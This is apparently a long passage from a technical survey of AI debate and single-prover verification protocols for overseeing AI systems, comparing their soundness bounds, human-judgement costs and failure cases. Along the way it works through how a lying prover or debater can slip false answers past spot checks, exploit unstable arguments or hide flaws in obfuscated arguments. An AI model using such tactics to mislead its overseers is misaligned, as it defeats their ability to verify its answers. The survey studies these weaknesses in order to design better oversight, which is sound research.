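In each debate, Alice's time is at most proportional to d × (T_D + qT), where T_D is the time she takes to break down a claim and T is the time she takes to answer a subclaim. With three levels of 99 papers (d = 3, q = 99), she gives 297 answers per debate, or about 87,000 in 293 debates. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same argument, but the debaters' time would grow with q^d. In this example, Alice would have to write out all 970,000 leaves.

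This comparison assumes that Alice can answer a large subclaim without working through everything below it. If she can't, T may be as large as the whole computation.

Theorem 4.2 gives no running time for Bob. His linear program has a condition for each sensitive block, and there can be almost 2^q blocks. For a majority vote, the formula replaces the linear program with one division, so Bob can handle the 99 papers that were too many for the proof of prover-estimator debate. For an arbitrary rule, the calculation can be very hard. Even checking whether a sensitive block exists means checking whether the rule can ever give the other result, which is the satisfiability problem and is NP-complete. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that all parties have agreed on.

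The judge answers one small question per debate, which makes 293 questions in the large example. The theorems also assume that people's answers are fixed and that an honest Alice predicts them perfectly. If she were wrong about 1% of the leaves that people judge, she would get through 293 debates without a loss only about 5% of the time. Forgiving a few losses would hardly help, because a liar may lose as few as 1.6% of debates. The rate of errors about human judgement therefore has to be well below 1/ρ^d. Stability does not remove this requirement, because Alice still loses any debate in which Bob draws a misjudged leaf, even if the argument as a whole survives a few such leaves.

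### Whether honest play is dominant

The theorems guarantee each debater a payoff. Whether this makes honest play dominant depends on the debater.

Honesty is weakly dominant for Alice. Her honest strategy wins with certainty whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better, though a lie can sometimes do equally well. For instance, if Bob always drew the first subclaim, Alice could safely lie about the fourth.

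Bob's lottery is not dominant in a single debate. If Alice always tells the lies in the survey example, a Bob who always draws the third reanalysis and then the third table beats her every time, while the lottery beats her 16% of the time. The lottery does guarantee Bob a payoff, and if he cannot tell true subclaims from false ones, no other strategy guarantees him more against the worst possible lies. UBC's *Domination* (2007), a set of lecture slides, calls this kind of strategy a maxmin strategy and the guaranteed payoff a safety level. The lottery becomes nearly dominant when the debate is repeated often enough. After 27 debates, it exposes Alice at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy could do more than one percentage point better.

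Alice's dominance also depends on her having a sufficiently stable argument for the question, so Li and colleagues' claim that "on each individual question, honesty is the best policy" does not hold for every question. Suppose the data are genuine and exactly two reanalyses reproduce the finding. The correct answer is now "yes", but Alice's honest answers have a sensitivity of 3, and she loses at once. If she falsely adds the third reanalysis, she passes the check. Bob draws that subclaim one time in five and may then expose it only two times in five, so she can win 92% of single debates with this lie. Over 27 debates, she would still lose about 89% of the time.

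Where Alice does have a stable argument, *every* Nash equilibrium gives the right answer. Honesty earns her a certain win, and the lottery gives any lie a chance of losing, so the lottery passes the test for honest equilibria. The same reasoning covers debaters who play slightly less than optimally. If neither could raise its chance of winning by more than α, then

probability of a wrong answer ≤ 2α × ρ^d.

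With ρ = 4, two levels and α = 0.0001, the limit on wrong answers is about 0.3%. Tolerances of the same size gave a limit of about 2% in prover-estimator debate. At ten levels, α would have to be below 5 in a billion to keep wrong answers under 1%. The limit holds for a single question only if both debaters play that well on that question. If they play that well only on average, it limits the average rate of wrong answers.

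### How much weaker the Stackelberg guarantee is

Li and colleagues call the guarantee of prover-estimator debate "technically much weaker" because it provides a winning Bob for each dishonest Alice, and this Bob may depend on her strategy in a complicated way.

That is true of only half of the earlier theorem, since its honest Alice already does well against every Bob.

Letting Alice commit first is not in itself a weakness either, because the minimax theorem implies that the leader in a zero-sum game loses nothing by going first when both players can mix strategies freely. But nobody has found a feasible mixture of small Bobs that does well against every Alice. In the new protocol, Bob doesn't need to store such a mixture, because he calculates a suitable lottery whenever he needs one.

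The step from average questions to single questions has a similar explanation. The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds for any distribution of questions, including one that always gives the same question. So it does cover single questions, but with a Bob who may have the answers to that question built in. Apart from the different payoffs, the two soundness theorems differ in the order of their quantifiers:

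- **Prover-estimator debate:** for every Alice and every distribution of questions, there is a Bob who limits what her wrong answers earn.
- **Sensitivity-based debate:** there is one Bob who, for every Alice and every question, makes a wrong answer risky.

The secret primes seem to defeat any single feasible Bob in prover-estimator debate, but they don't help Alice here, so "much weaker" is a fair description of Bob's half of the guarantee. Li and colleagues add that dominant strategies are easier to train, but none of these theorems is about learning.

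### Why ρ^d is hard to beat

The paper also shows that no protocol can use far fewer oracle queries on the same argument. Theorem 5.1 applies to argument trees in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf has a different question. It combines Bob and the judge into one checker that sees the whole tree, can exchange any number of messages with Alice, and asks the human-judgement oracle m questions. For every such checker, a second set of human answers reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's probability of saying "yes" by at most m/ρ^d.

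A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

In the example with 970,000 leaves, ρ^d is 64, so if every step has a sensitivity of 4, a checker with a 1% error rate needs at least 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293.

The proof relies on a checker being unable to examine every answer. In the survey example, however a checker chooses the one answer it examines, there is some sensitive block that it misses at least 3/5 of the time. The second set of human answers differs from the first only in a block like that, and each level reduces the checker's chance of detecting the difference by another factor of ρ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same bound follows from earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan on functions built out of smaller functions, to which their version adds the setting of a debate.

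They call the protocol "instance-optimal" because the bound applies to the particular argument under debate, not only to the hardest one. But the theorem treats that argument as fixed, so it doesn't rule out a more stable argument for the same answer.

The bound also counts Bob's questions to the oracle along with the judge's. If it counted only the judge's, doubly-efficient debate, which needs a single human judgement, would contradict it. The bound therefore applies to the total work of checking, not to the time of human judges. Bob could save most of that time by predicting the human answer to each leaf and calling in a person only when he disagrees with Alice. If he predicts perfectly, as the model allows, one human judgement per question would be enough, although he would still need around ρ^d debates to find a false leaf.

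### Looking inside the black box

Li and colleagues conclude in their introduction that further progress requires giving up the assumption that human judgement is a black box. The proof depends heavily on this assumption because it changes the answers in one small block and leaves all the others alone, which is always possible with a black box. But real human judgements are connected, so somebody who changed their mind about one reanalysis would probably change it about others that used the same method.

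Structure in the correct answers could make false answers much easier to catch. Suppose the correct answers to a long numbered list of questions always lie on a straight line. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so Alice could not change only a few answers and still have a line. If she committed to a false line, at most one of her answers would be correct, and checking one random question would almost certainly expose it.

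In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove a result of this kind for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which generalise straight lines. Their verifier needs only one oracle query if the cheating side is limited to polynomial time. They see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a comparable structure.

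Li and colleagues are less categorical in their closing discussion than in their introduction. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the classical methods would require, but they don't rule out a milder assumption. They also suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computation, which would still treat human judgement as a black box. Their lower bound doesn't settle whether this could work, because in its proof Alice behaves identically under both sets of human answers, and a debater with limited computation may not always be able to do that.

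## The view that the second debater can be dropped

All the protocols so far rely on a second model to catch the first one's lies. In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Chen and colleagues try to do without the second model. They object that debate needs two equally able models with an incentive to argue against each other, and that one of them must be truthful. This last requirement worries them most. Guan and colleagues add that debate puts a powerful model on the verifier's side, even though oversight matters most when nobody knows whether to trust any model.

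The soundness theorems for debate rely on an honest debater to refute false claims. At equilibrium, the incentives lead a debater to do this, but training may not reach equilibrium. With a single prover, the verifier has to find false claims itself, so its protection doesn't depend on how well anyone trained a second model.

### Why a black box defeats the classical proofs

Single-prover proofs exist for every question in PSPACE, but they work by turning the computation into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes a × b, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and a whole program becomes a polynomial. A liar has to defend a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. The verifier therefore checks the claim at a random point, such as a = 5, which almost certainly exposes a lie.

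Using the theorem IP = PSPACE to drop the second debater requires a formula for every step of the judgement, because the proof evaluates the formula at values other than 0 and 1. A person can judge a study from a description made of yes-or-no facts, but cannot say what the judgement would be if one of the facts had the value 5. In complexity theory, a theorem relativises if it remains true whatever oracle the parties consult, such as a human judge, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

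*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no cleverer method can help with every program. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random. For any running time t, some t-step programs require the verifier to make a number of oracle queries proportional to t, so the verifier saves little by not running the program itself. This holds even if the two sides exchange many messages and the verifier only has to resist cheaters with limited computation.

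In the survey program, which reports whether an odd number of 1,000 people said "yes", a lone prover can cheat by picking one person at random, pretending that this person gave the opposite answer, and otherwise following the honest instructions. Its messages are exactly those an honest prover would send if the person really had answered that way. A verifier that asks ten people has at most a 1% chance of asking that person. If it doesn't, everything it sees fits a true claim, and completeness requires it to accept true claims.

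In a debate, an opponent who knows the answers would name that person, and the verifier would need to ask only one question. A single-prover protocol has no opponent, so it has to restrict either the program or the oracle instead.

### Programs that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a program ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a program reviews 1,000 studies by asking people whether each one is sound, and outputs "yes" if more than half are. If only 400 are sound, a prover has to misreport at least 101 studies, more than 10%, to get a "yes". A verifier that asks people about 44 studies chosen at random then has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one false answer.

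The definition requires robustness on every input, so a majority vote does not strictly qualify. For example, if 505 studies were sound, five wrong answers would reverse the result. Guan and colleagues need the program to be robust only on the question at hand.

Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended stability, by arguing that a result means little if a few mistaken answers can change it. They suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human errors, but it does little against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If a claim needs 1,000 subclaims to be true and five people judge each one, the prover can reverse the result by changing three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, compared with one of 1,000, or 0.1%, when one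 person judges each subclaim. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a theorem.

### Spot checks without a written list

In the example with 44 checks, the prover had fixed its list of answers in advance, and the verifier knew that they added up to the stated result. In practice, the list is too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier also cannot assume that the prover has a fixed list, because the prover might invent each entry when asked.

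The basic protocol handles programs with non-adaptive queries, meaning that no query depends on the answer to another. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier checks a claim about a long list by reading only a few entries. The verifier catches a false claim if making it true would require changing more than a fraction ε of the list.

1. The prover runs the program and records every query and answer. The two sides then run the proof of proximity for the claim that this list leads to "yes". It ends with a set of positions for the verifier to read and a rule for judging what it finds there.
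2. The prover sends the queries and answers at those positions. The verifier applies the rule and puts each query to the oracle to check the answer.
3. The prover shows that these are the queries the program really makes. They depend only on the question, so a classical interactive proof is enough.

Suppose the correct result is "no". If the entries pass the checks in steps 2 and 3, they almost certainly match the true list, as if the verifier had read that list directly. The true list leads to "no", and so does every list within a fraction ε of it, because the program is robust. The proof of proximity therefore almost certainly rejects. The prover never has to commit to a list, because the checks leave it no useful alternative to the true one.

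The honest prover must still predict the oracle's answers. If it mispredicts 1% of human judgements, it passes all 44 spot checks about 64% of the time. In the transcript version of doubly-efficient debate, an opponent with unlimited computation would find any mistake in the whole list, so an honest prover that makes a few errors is more likely to pass under spot checks.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

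A reviewer might first ask which studies are sound and then ask follow-up questions only about those. The verifier needs to know answers from the first stage to check that a follow-up question is the right one, so the classical proof in step 3 no longer works.

A second proof of proximity, about the first-stage list, is not quite enough, because it shows only that the follow-up questions fit *some* list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier asks to read.

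Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a short checksum of each stage's list at the start. No two lists close to the true one may have the same checksum. For example, if studies 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 out of eight are sound, the checksum could be the sum of those numbers, 19. The table shows the checksum after a change to any one answer.

| Answer changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
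|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 18 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 25 | 12 | 27 |

All eight differ from each other and from 19. A prover who sends 25 can therefore change only the answer about study 6, and must keep that change for the rest of the proof. The real protocol uses error-correcting codes, which do the same for lists with many changes. Each proof of proximity now also covers the checksums. The first stage's queries depend only on the question, so the verifier can check them directly. The argument then proceeds one stage at a time.

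### Limiting the cheater's computation

These protocols are statistically sound, meaning they work even against a prover with unlimited computation. Chen and colleagues also give a more efficient protocol that is computationally sound, meaning it works only against provers that run in polynomial time.

In this version, the prover commits to its list with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the entries. It then proves that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to "yes". The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, and the prover reveals those entries with evidence that they belong to the committed list. The verifier then checks each revealed answer with the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers in the list are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers this probability as far as needed.

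A prover with unlimited computation could find two lists with the same fingerprint and reveal entries from whichever list suited it. The protocol therefore assumes that finding such lists is infeasible. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on such unproven assumptions, which AI is putting under increasing scrutiny. Oversight has to deal with provers that are better at mathematics than the people who chose the assumption.

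Their own protocol avoids cryptography by rewinding the prover. The prover works out its whole list without sending it. For each entry it needs, the verifier restores the prover to the moment just after the list was finished and asks for that entry alone. The prover cannot adapt one answer to another, because it never sees the verifier's other requests.

Guan and colleagues ran this protocol on programs that queried a small classifier of handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The verifier made about 76 queries, and the protocol's chance of accepting a false result was at most one in a trillion. If that bound comes from random checks alone, about three in ten answers had to be wrong to produce a false result, so the test programs were very robust. Verification was faster than running the program directly only for programs that made more than about seven million queries.

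### Oracles that are polynomials

The other way around the impossibility result is to require the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial O, with no restriction on the program. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the program's i-th query and F(i) is the answer to it. If the answers are right, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z, including values that don't correspond to a query.

The verifier picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle to check that O(G(u)) equals F(u). If even one answer in the program is false, O(G(x)) and F(x) are different polynomials. For a program with a million queries and an oracle of degree 1,000, they agree at no more than a billion points. If u comes from a set of 2¹²⁸ values, the verifier has less than a one in 10²⁹ chance of missing the false answer with a single oracle query.

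But G(u), like the value a = 5 in the classical proofs, almost never makes sense to a person as a question. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, which makes the method more plausible for checking claims about a fixed collection of documents. Even then, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it.

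Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose a third way, in which the oracle adds a digital signature to each answer. The verifier can then check the answers without asking again, for any program and any oracle. This suits laboratory tests and databases. With human judgement, only the person can sign, so the prover must get a signed answer from them to every question. This gives up the main saving, which comes from predicting the person's answers instead of asking for them.

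### What the verifier has to do

The resource requirements of Chen and colleagues' four protocols grow as follows, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors, query length and, in the last two rows, the size of the cryptographic keys. The program makes ℓ oracle queries in d stages, its longest chain of steps has length D, and the question has length n. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ).

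| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive queries | any prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| Adaptive queries, checksums | any prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Adaptive queries, hash | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | n | 1 |

The term εℓD can be large. With a million queries (ℓ), ε = 1% and D = 100, it equals a million, so the verifier may save no computing time. But the term adds only machine time, since the number of human judgements depends only on ε, σ and d. Guan and colleagues' protocol removes the term without cryptography, but its verifier has to read the whole program once beforehand.

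In the argument with three levels of 99 papers and a two-thirds majority at every level, a prover has to change 17 answers at each level to reverse the result, which means 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,000 leaves, or about 0.5%. Catching this with 99% probability takes about 908 human judgements with random checks and 293 with sensitivity-based debate. Random checks need more because they include papers that already count against the claim, which the liar has no reason to misreport. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgement, because the opponent points to a false leaf.

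### Models that prove their own answers

A sound verifier is useful only if some model can convince it of true answers. The classical definition requires the honest prover to succeed on every question, but nobody can expect that of a trained network. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets different standards for the prover and the verifier.

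A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. This probability is averaged over questions, but soundness is still a worst-case guarantee. On every question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the prover has unlimited computation and has read the verifier's code.

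Together, these conditions imply that the model is right at least a fraction β − s of the time. If it convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and s is 1%, at least 89% of its answers are correct. An accepted answer can still have less than a 99% chance of being correct. On questions so hard that the model is right once in a hundred attempts, as many wrong answers as right ones might pass. Repeating the check solves this problem by reducing s.

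Amit and colleagues also prove that a model can learn to do this by imitating successful proofs. Under their bound, halving the share of questions the model fails on takes four times as many examples. They assume that the measure of success is a concave function of the model's weights, so that steady improvement leads to the best possible model. This assumption generally doesn't hold for neural networks.

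A poorly trained self-proving model fails to prove some true answers, but the verifier still rarely accepts false ones. In a debate, a poorly trained opponent lets false answers through. This difference is the best reason to prefer a single prover where a suitable verifier exists. Amit and colleagues take the verifier as given, and Chen and colleagues supply verifiers for some programs that include human judgement.

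### The reply from the side of debate

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argued in 2025 that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it works with any oracle. Human judgement is a black box, and nobody knows what future models will be able to compute, so a theorem that depends on an oracle's inner structure may not apply to the oracle developers have. Chen and colleagues quote this claim and start from it. Their protocols for robust programs relativise, but their protocol for low-degree oracles does not.

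The protocols for robust programs don't cover many of the tasks that debate was proposed for. Chen and colleagues' own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is harmful, a person who reads 44 clauses at random has a 4.4% chance of finding it, and would have to read 990 for a 99% chance. Barbara and colleagues' theorem suggests that no single-prover protocol can do much better without some structure to exploit. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent points out the harmful clause and a person reads that clause.

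Debate has this advantage only if people always give the same answer to the same question. When their answers vary, doubly-efficient debate also needs a stable program and millions of judgements. Chen and colleagues' theorems do not cover that case, because their oracle is a fixed function.

Dropping the opponent doesn't reduce the prover's work either. The prover has to predict every human answer the program uses, as in doubly-efficient debate, whereas sensitivity-based debate expands only the part in dispute. The verifier also needs a description of the program to tell whether the prover asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier about a task that nobody knows how to describe as a program.

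## Which true answers the honest side can defend

Every strong guarantee against lies leaves the honest side unable to defend some true answers. A long, true argument can look the same to a judge as a false one with a well-hidden flaw, so rules that reject the false argument also reject the true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this tradeoff in their 2025 protocol. A prover who knows the right answer but has only unstable arguments for it loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones.

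### Four conditions on an argument

In doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers, the honest side can defend an answer only if both debaters can write out the argument for it in full. If human answers vary at random, the program must also be K-Lipschitz, meaning a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the result by at most K times as much. Prover-estimator and sensitivity-based debate require ρ-stability, which limits the error on a claim to ρ times the largest error on any of its subclaims. The single-prover protocols for robust programs require a result that stays the same when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

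Two example arguments can be compared under these conditions. The first is a proof of 1,024 steps, all of which must be right. The second has four levels, and at each level a claim rests on nine subclaims and holds if most of them are true. This gives it 9⁴ = 6,561 leaves. All of its subclaims are true.

| | Proof with 1,024 necessary steps | Four levels of nine true subclaims, decided by majority |
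|---|---|---|
| Length of the full argument | 1,024 steps | 6,561 leaves |
| K | 1,024 | about 1.9 |
| ρ^d | 1,024 | about 10.5 |
| Wrong answers needed to reverse the result | 1 (0.1%) | 625 (9.5%) |

K is much smaller than ρ^d for the majority argument because K is defined for independent errors on different questions, which mostly cancel out in a vote. The definition of ρ allows errors to coincide in the worst possible way. Someone who coordinated the errors could reverse the result every time while making each leaf wrong only 9.5% of the time.

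Both K and ρ roughly measure how many separate places an answer could fail in, so a single decisive step does no harm. If a claim has 1,000 subclaims but depends on only one, K and ρ are both 1, since everybody knows which subclaim to check. Robustness rules out this case, because one wrong answer in 1,000 reverses the result. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust rule has fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, so robustness implies stability but not the other way round. They still regard the two frameworks as incomparable, because the single-prover protocols need the whole program at the start, while a debater can build a stable argument as the debate goes on.

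Only the full-transcript protocol handles the 1,024-step proof with little work. The debaters write and check 1,024 steps, and a person judges one. This advantage disappears if human answers vary at random. With K = 1,024 and the published constants, the protocol then needs about 21 trillion human answers, whereas having people check the whole proof would take 1,024.

### What a debate gains on each argument

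In prover-estimator debate, a natural way to break down the proof is to halve it repeatedly. Each half must be right, so ρ is 2, and ten halvings lead to a single step. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is therefore

1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/2¹¹ = 1/2,048.

Other ways of splitting the proof are worse. With 32 parts of 32 steps each, ρ is 32 and d is 2, which gives 1/32,768. Listing all 1,024 steps at once gives about one in a million. ρ^d is 1,024 however the prover splits the proof.

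Debate gains nothing here over checking one step at random, which finds a single false step with probability 1/1,024. In sensitivity-based debate, Bob tosses a fair coin at each halving, so he ends up checking a random step. Exposing a lie with 99% probability takes about 4,700 debates, and a person could read the whole proof with less effort. The estimator in prover-estimator debate does no better. Its error allowance η must be well below 1/2,048, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is already more than four million at η = 1/2,048.

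The majority argument does much better. With nine true subclaims and a majority of five, ρ is 9/5 = 1.8, and at depth 4 the honest payoff is

1/1.8⁵ ≈ 1/19.

This is a large gain for an argument with 6,561 leaves. But the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. For q = 9 this is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, roughly 20,000 times the number of leaves. By this bound, writing out the whole argument would take the debaters far less work.

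Deeper arguments could reverse this, since each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q but leaves 2^(3q) unchanged. However, each level also shrinks the honest payoff by a factor of ρ, so η has to shrink with it, and the estimator's computation grows by a factor of about ρ². Depth therefore helps only if ρ² is less than q. With nine subclaims, depth helps if all nine are true, since ρ² is 3.24, but not if only six are true, since ρ² is then 9.

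Sensitivity-based debate avoids the factor 2²⁷. For the majority argument, about 46 debates would expose a lie with 99% probability. Alice would give around 1,700 answers in total, and people would judge 46 leaves.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes raised the problem of lost truths in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post in mid-2025. She admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debates that break claims down. As she understood it, the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all of its steps. She also thought that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post with Christiano, and that it was a bit misleading for the paper's title to refer to avoiding obfuscation. The corrected version of July 2026 keeps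 the title, but the word "mitigate" is used in its abstract.

Jacob Pfau suggested that the result could still be new to people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes had always held this view, because a protocol can be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 was how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

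She saw two possible ways around the problem. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because such false arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Alternatively, a better protocol might recognise when debaters could tell which part of an argument contains a flaw. For example, the proof of a primality test may be long, but mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to find an error is good evidence that there is none. By contrast, nobody has that kind of insight into where the factors of RSA-2048 lie.

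Irving agreed. He thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and wanted new datasets built to look for it. Pfau proposed one in which the judge must decide whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot, and a dishonest debater may present a different, equally correct proof. The honest debater then has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

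### What the 2026 correction changes

All these comments concern the 2025 version of the protocol, whose definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The point about completeness does not depend on that definition, but Barnes's remark that conjunctive arguments are "out" does, because she took stability to mean that the error on a claim is smaller than the largest error on its subclaims. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it permits an argument that needs every step, but with a drawback. For 1,024 steps the drawback cancels the benefit, so her conclusion still holds for long proofs, though short ones remain feasible.

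The physics arguments from the 2020 experiments may be an intermediate case. Suppose one of the honest arguments, written out in full, had 100 leaves, all necessary. Sensitivity-based debate would then need about 460 repetitions to expose a lie with 99% probability, which is feasible for AI debaters. But if the judge disagreed with the honest debater on one leaf in 100, the honest debater would have only about a 1% chance of getting through all 460 repetitions without a loss.

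The correction matters most for independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post reports a proof that a stable argument exists whenever people can support the smallest claims with enough independent evidence. The proof uses von Neumann's method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by majority vote. If nine pieces of evidence are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent evidence.

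Under the corrected definition, Bob doesn't have to treat the nine pieces as independent. He can say that five of them, chosen at random, fail together 18% of the time, which gives each piece a 10% chance of failing but the majority an 18% chance. For any rule whose result depends on its subclaims, ρ is at least 1, so errors cannot shrink as they move up the argument. Extra evidence helps a prover who can replace a chain of necessary steps with a vote, but adding it under each step does not make the chain less sensitive to errors. In the 1,024-step proof, adding nine pieces of evidence under each step raises the overall sensitivity from 1,024 to about 1,843.

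Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and debate the rest. This would deal with long proofs if the remaining claims rest on many pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science. It would not work for a contract, which can't be checked in Lean and is safe only if every clause is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. Debaters have to read all of such a document, as they do in doubly-efficient debate.

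### Knowing the answer to every subclaim

The theorem requires the honest prover to have a stable argument and to know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. Irving explained in his reply to Barnes that without the second condition, a prover could make almost any argument stable with an algebraic trick that extends the problem to a polynomial.

In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line, and the disputed claim corresponds to its value at 0. That value can be calculated from the values at 1 and 2, at 3 and 4, or at 5 and 6, so the prover can produce as many separate pieces of evidence as a majority vote needs. But working out the values at those other points may be far harder than answering the original question, and a prover who cannot do so has no honest answers to give. Irving called such constructions "silly".

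The condition excludes truths that a model knows but can't justify to a person by answering smaller questions. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. They argue that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not write down an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts make the reasoning short, but the expert may have no step-by-step argument for the concepts themselves.

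Barnes, crediting Christiano, gave unsupervised translation as a case where a compact and stable argument is unlikely to exist. A model might learn to translate a language from a mass of text without ever seeing a translation. Its reasons for translating a word a certain way could then be spread over all of that text, far too much to write out. Protocols that expand only the disputed part would still need the model to answer questions about pieces of those reasons. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. They suggest that developers will sometimes have to trust what a model has learned from data instead of verifying it case by case.

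### When people are wrong

All these guarantees treat human judgement as the truth, even when it is mistaken, but a stable argument gives some protection against such mistakes. In the majority argument with 6,561 leaves, people would have to misjudge at least 625 to reverse the result. An honest Alice predicts their mistakes, gives the answers they would give, and still reaches the right conclusion. But the sensitivity limit, ρ, has to leave room for those mistakes. If people misjudge one leaf in a group of nine, only eight of her answers there are "true", and the group's sensitivity rises from 1.8 to 2. With ρ set at 1.8, she would lose any debate that reached that group. Raising ρ to 2 avoids this, but increases ρ^d from 10.5 to 16. The 1,024-step proof has no such protection, because one misjudged step reverses its result.

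Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes building this protection into the rules. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that rejects at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win at equilibrium exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of human errors on at most a fraction ε of questions.

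Whether Alice can win with the majority argument then depends on which questions count towards ε. Suppose ε is 1%, and people ordinarily face a million different questions equally often. Bob can then rewrite 10,000 answers, which is enough to cover all 6,561 leaves of the argument, so Alice cannot win with it. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the answers that matter for any particular question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can reject all of them if he chooses his rule after seeing the question.

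If ε instead refers to the questions that come up in the debate, Bob can rewrite only 65 leaves, but he needs 625. In the 1,024-step proof he can rewrite ten steps, and one would be enough. But the assumption about people is harder to believe here, because Irving warns that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet. People could be right 99% of the time in ordinary life and still be wrong about most of these questions.

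Bob's rejection rule may also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff is reset to this saved state and decides whether to reject it. His answers therefore cannot depend on how the debate has gone, and the verifier can check on a random sample of questions that he does not reject too many. But Cliff must have thought about a great many questions in advance. Irving would like to build up the rule gradually during the debate, but does not know how, since different branches can lead to the same question. He also leaves open what the method achieves when the debaters have limited computation.

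Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the true answers are unknown. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This gives the largest margin that still allows useful progress, but that margin may not be large enough.

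### Later work on human error

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect human errors to be common and correlated. The paper is about AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe. Many of the tasks in this research have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. A low human error rate on ordinary questions would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate on the questions that trained debaters produce.

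Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate has a good way of combining correlated evidence. Stability limits the damage from errors that coincide only while they affect few enough subclaims. In the literature review where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, 17 errors among those 66 reverse the majority. If 20 of the supporting papers rely on the same flawed method, and people wrongly believe the method is sound, that one misunderstanding causes more than enough errors to reverse it. Each judgement looks like a separate piece of evidence, and the argument passes the sensitivity check. Brown-Cohen and Irving had asked in 2025 whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, and left the question to experiment.

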